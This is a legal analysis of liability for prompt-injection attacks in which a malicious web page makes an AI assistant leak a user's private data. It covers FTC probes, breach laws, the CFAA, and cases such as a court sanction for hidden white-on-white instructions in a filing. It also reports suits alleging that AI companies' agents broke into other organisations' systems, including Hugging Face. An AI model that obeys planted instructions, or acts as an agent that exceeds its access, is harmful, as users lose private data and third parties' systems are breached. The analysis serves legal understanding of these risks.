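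Two years earlier, Ferguson had objected when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls the argument that a developer is not liable merely because third parties misuse its general tool. A provider defending itself over a leak caused by a malicious page would surely cite that argument.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). In October it demanded documents about incidents in which the companies' agents had entered other organisations' systems. It also demanded marketing material and privacy policies, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*, so the documents could include evidence about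 the companies' security claims.

The FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue, so the woman's claim would rest on state law. Every state requires companies to tell residents about certain breaches, but most of these laws cover only listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number or bank login. Only some states' laws cover a leaked hospital appointment. A company that only holds data for another business usually has to report a breach to that business, which then tells the residents, much as a processor reports to a controller under the GDPR.

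California goes further by letting victims claim a fixed sum, roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving any loss. This applies when inadequate security leads to the theft of listed kinds of data. A page that stole such data from 100,000 users could cost the provider at least $10 million.

Terms of use are a larger obstacle to users' claims in the United States than in Europe. American courts often enforce terms that cap damages or send disputes to private arbitration, but California doesn't let a contract waive the claim for stolen data. In November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney warned that terms of service might not fully protect the maker of an agent that mishandles users' money, and mentioned product liability as one way around them (Hill, 2026, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*). The case is harder to make when a leak costs the user no money.

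### Whether planting the text is a crime

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), fits this attack badly, even though the attacker's conduct looks like hacking. The Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared this to gates that are either up or down. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that the attacker never passes a gate, because the attacker writes on their own site and the assistant opens the user's mail with the user's permission. Khanna wrote the article as an undergraduate, but it follows the wording of the statute closely and identifies a real difficulty.

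An appeal court decision in August 2026 gives the argument some support. Amazon had sued Perplexity over an AI browser that shops for users, and a lower court had barred the browser from Amazon's site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon's site. An attacker's lawyer could argue that a user whose assistant leaks her mail has likewise accessed her own mail with her own tool. A prosecutor could reply that the attacker was the one using the tool at that moment. The court did not address this question, and it said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

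Another part of the CFAA covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer. Khanna doubts whether ordinary language on a web page qualifies, though "information" seems broad enough to include it. The damage requirement is harder to meet, because the statute defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying an email leaves the original intact, so a theft may fall outside this part. Planted text that makes the assistant delete files fits it much better.

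Some other countries have laws that fit more easily. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. That describes an attacker who plants instructions for an assistant to send out a stranger's mail. The instructions would be good evidence of intent, since they have to identify the data and the address to send it to.

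Khanna proposes that Congress extend the CFAA to cases in which an outsider makes an authorised system act against its user's aims, and that companies deploying agents have a duty to take reasonable precautions. The new offence would need careful drafting, because some site owners plant instructions only to protect their content from AI systems, and a broad offence could cover them too.

### Cases so far

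There is no known case, decided or pending, in which a user sued because a malicious page made an assistant leak private data. The prompt injection cases that have reached the courts involve different facts.

OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search service, sued its rival Pathway Medical for computer fraud in February 2025, alleging that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections to extract trade secrets. Pathway allegedly typed the instructions directly into the product, so the question of who accessed the system was much simpler than when a malicious page supplies the instructions. The case ended without a ruling in October 2025, after Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A judge has since allowed computer fraud and contract claims against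 Doximity to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*.

A Connecticut court penalised Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself against the New York Bariatric Group, for filing a motion that contained tiny white-on-white instructions for any AI system that read it. *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the instructions told the system to rule in Elliott's favour and that the judge barred him from filing electronically. CyberPeace's *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* suggests that the decision of 6 August 2026 may be the first of its kind in the United States. The judge was using a court's power over the people who appear before it, which would not reach the anonymous owner of a website.

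Two pending suits in California could clarify what AI companies owe to outsiders. In September 2026 a nonprofit sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). In November four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the state's unfair competition law, accusing them of failing to control agents that broke into other people's systems (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). Neither suit depends on a malicious page, and the November plaintiffs want a court order, not compensation.

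The lack of lawsuits by users is poor evidence that they have suffered no leaks. A victim who saw a normal summary has no reason to sue, and one who discovered the leak might have to go to private arbitration, which leaves no public judgment.
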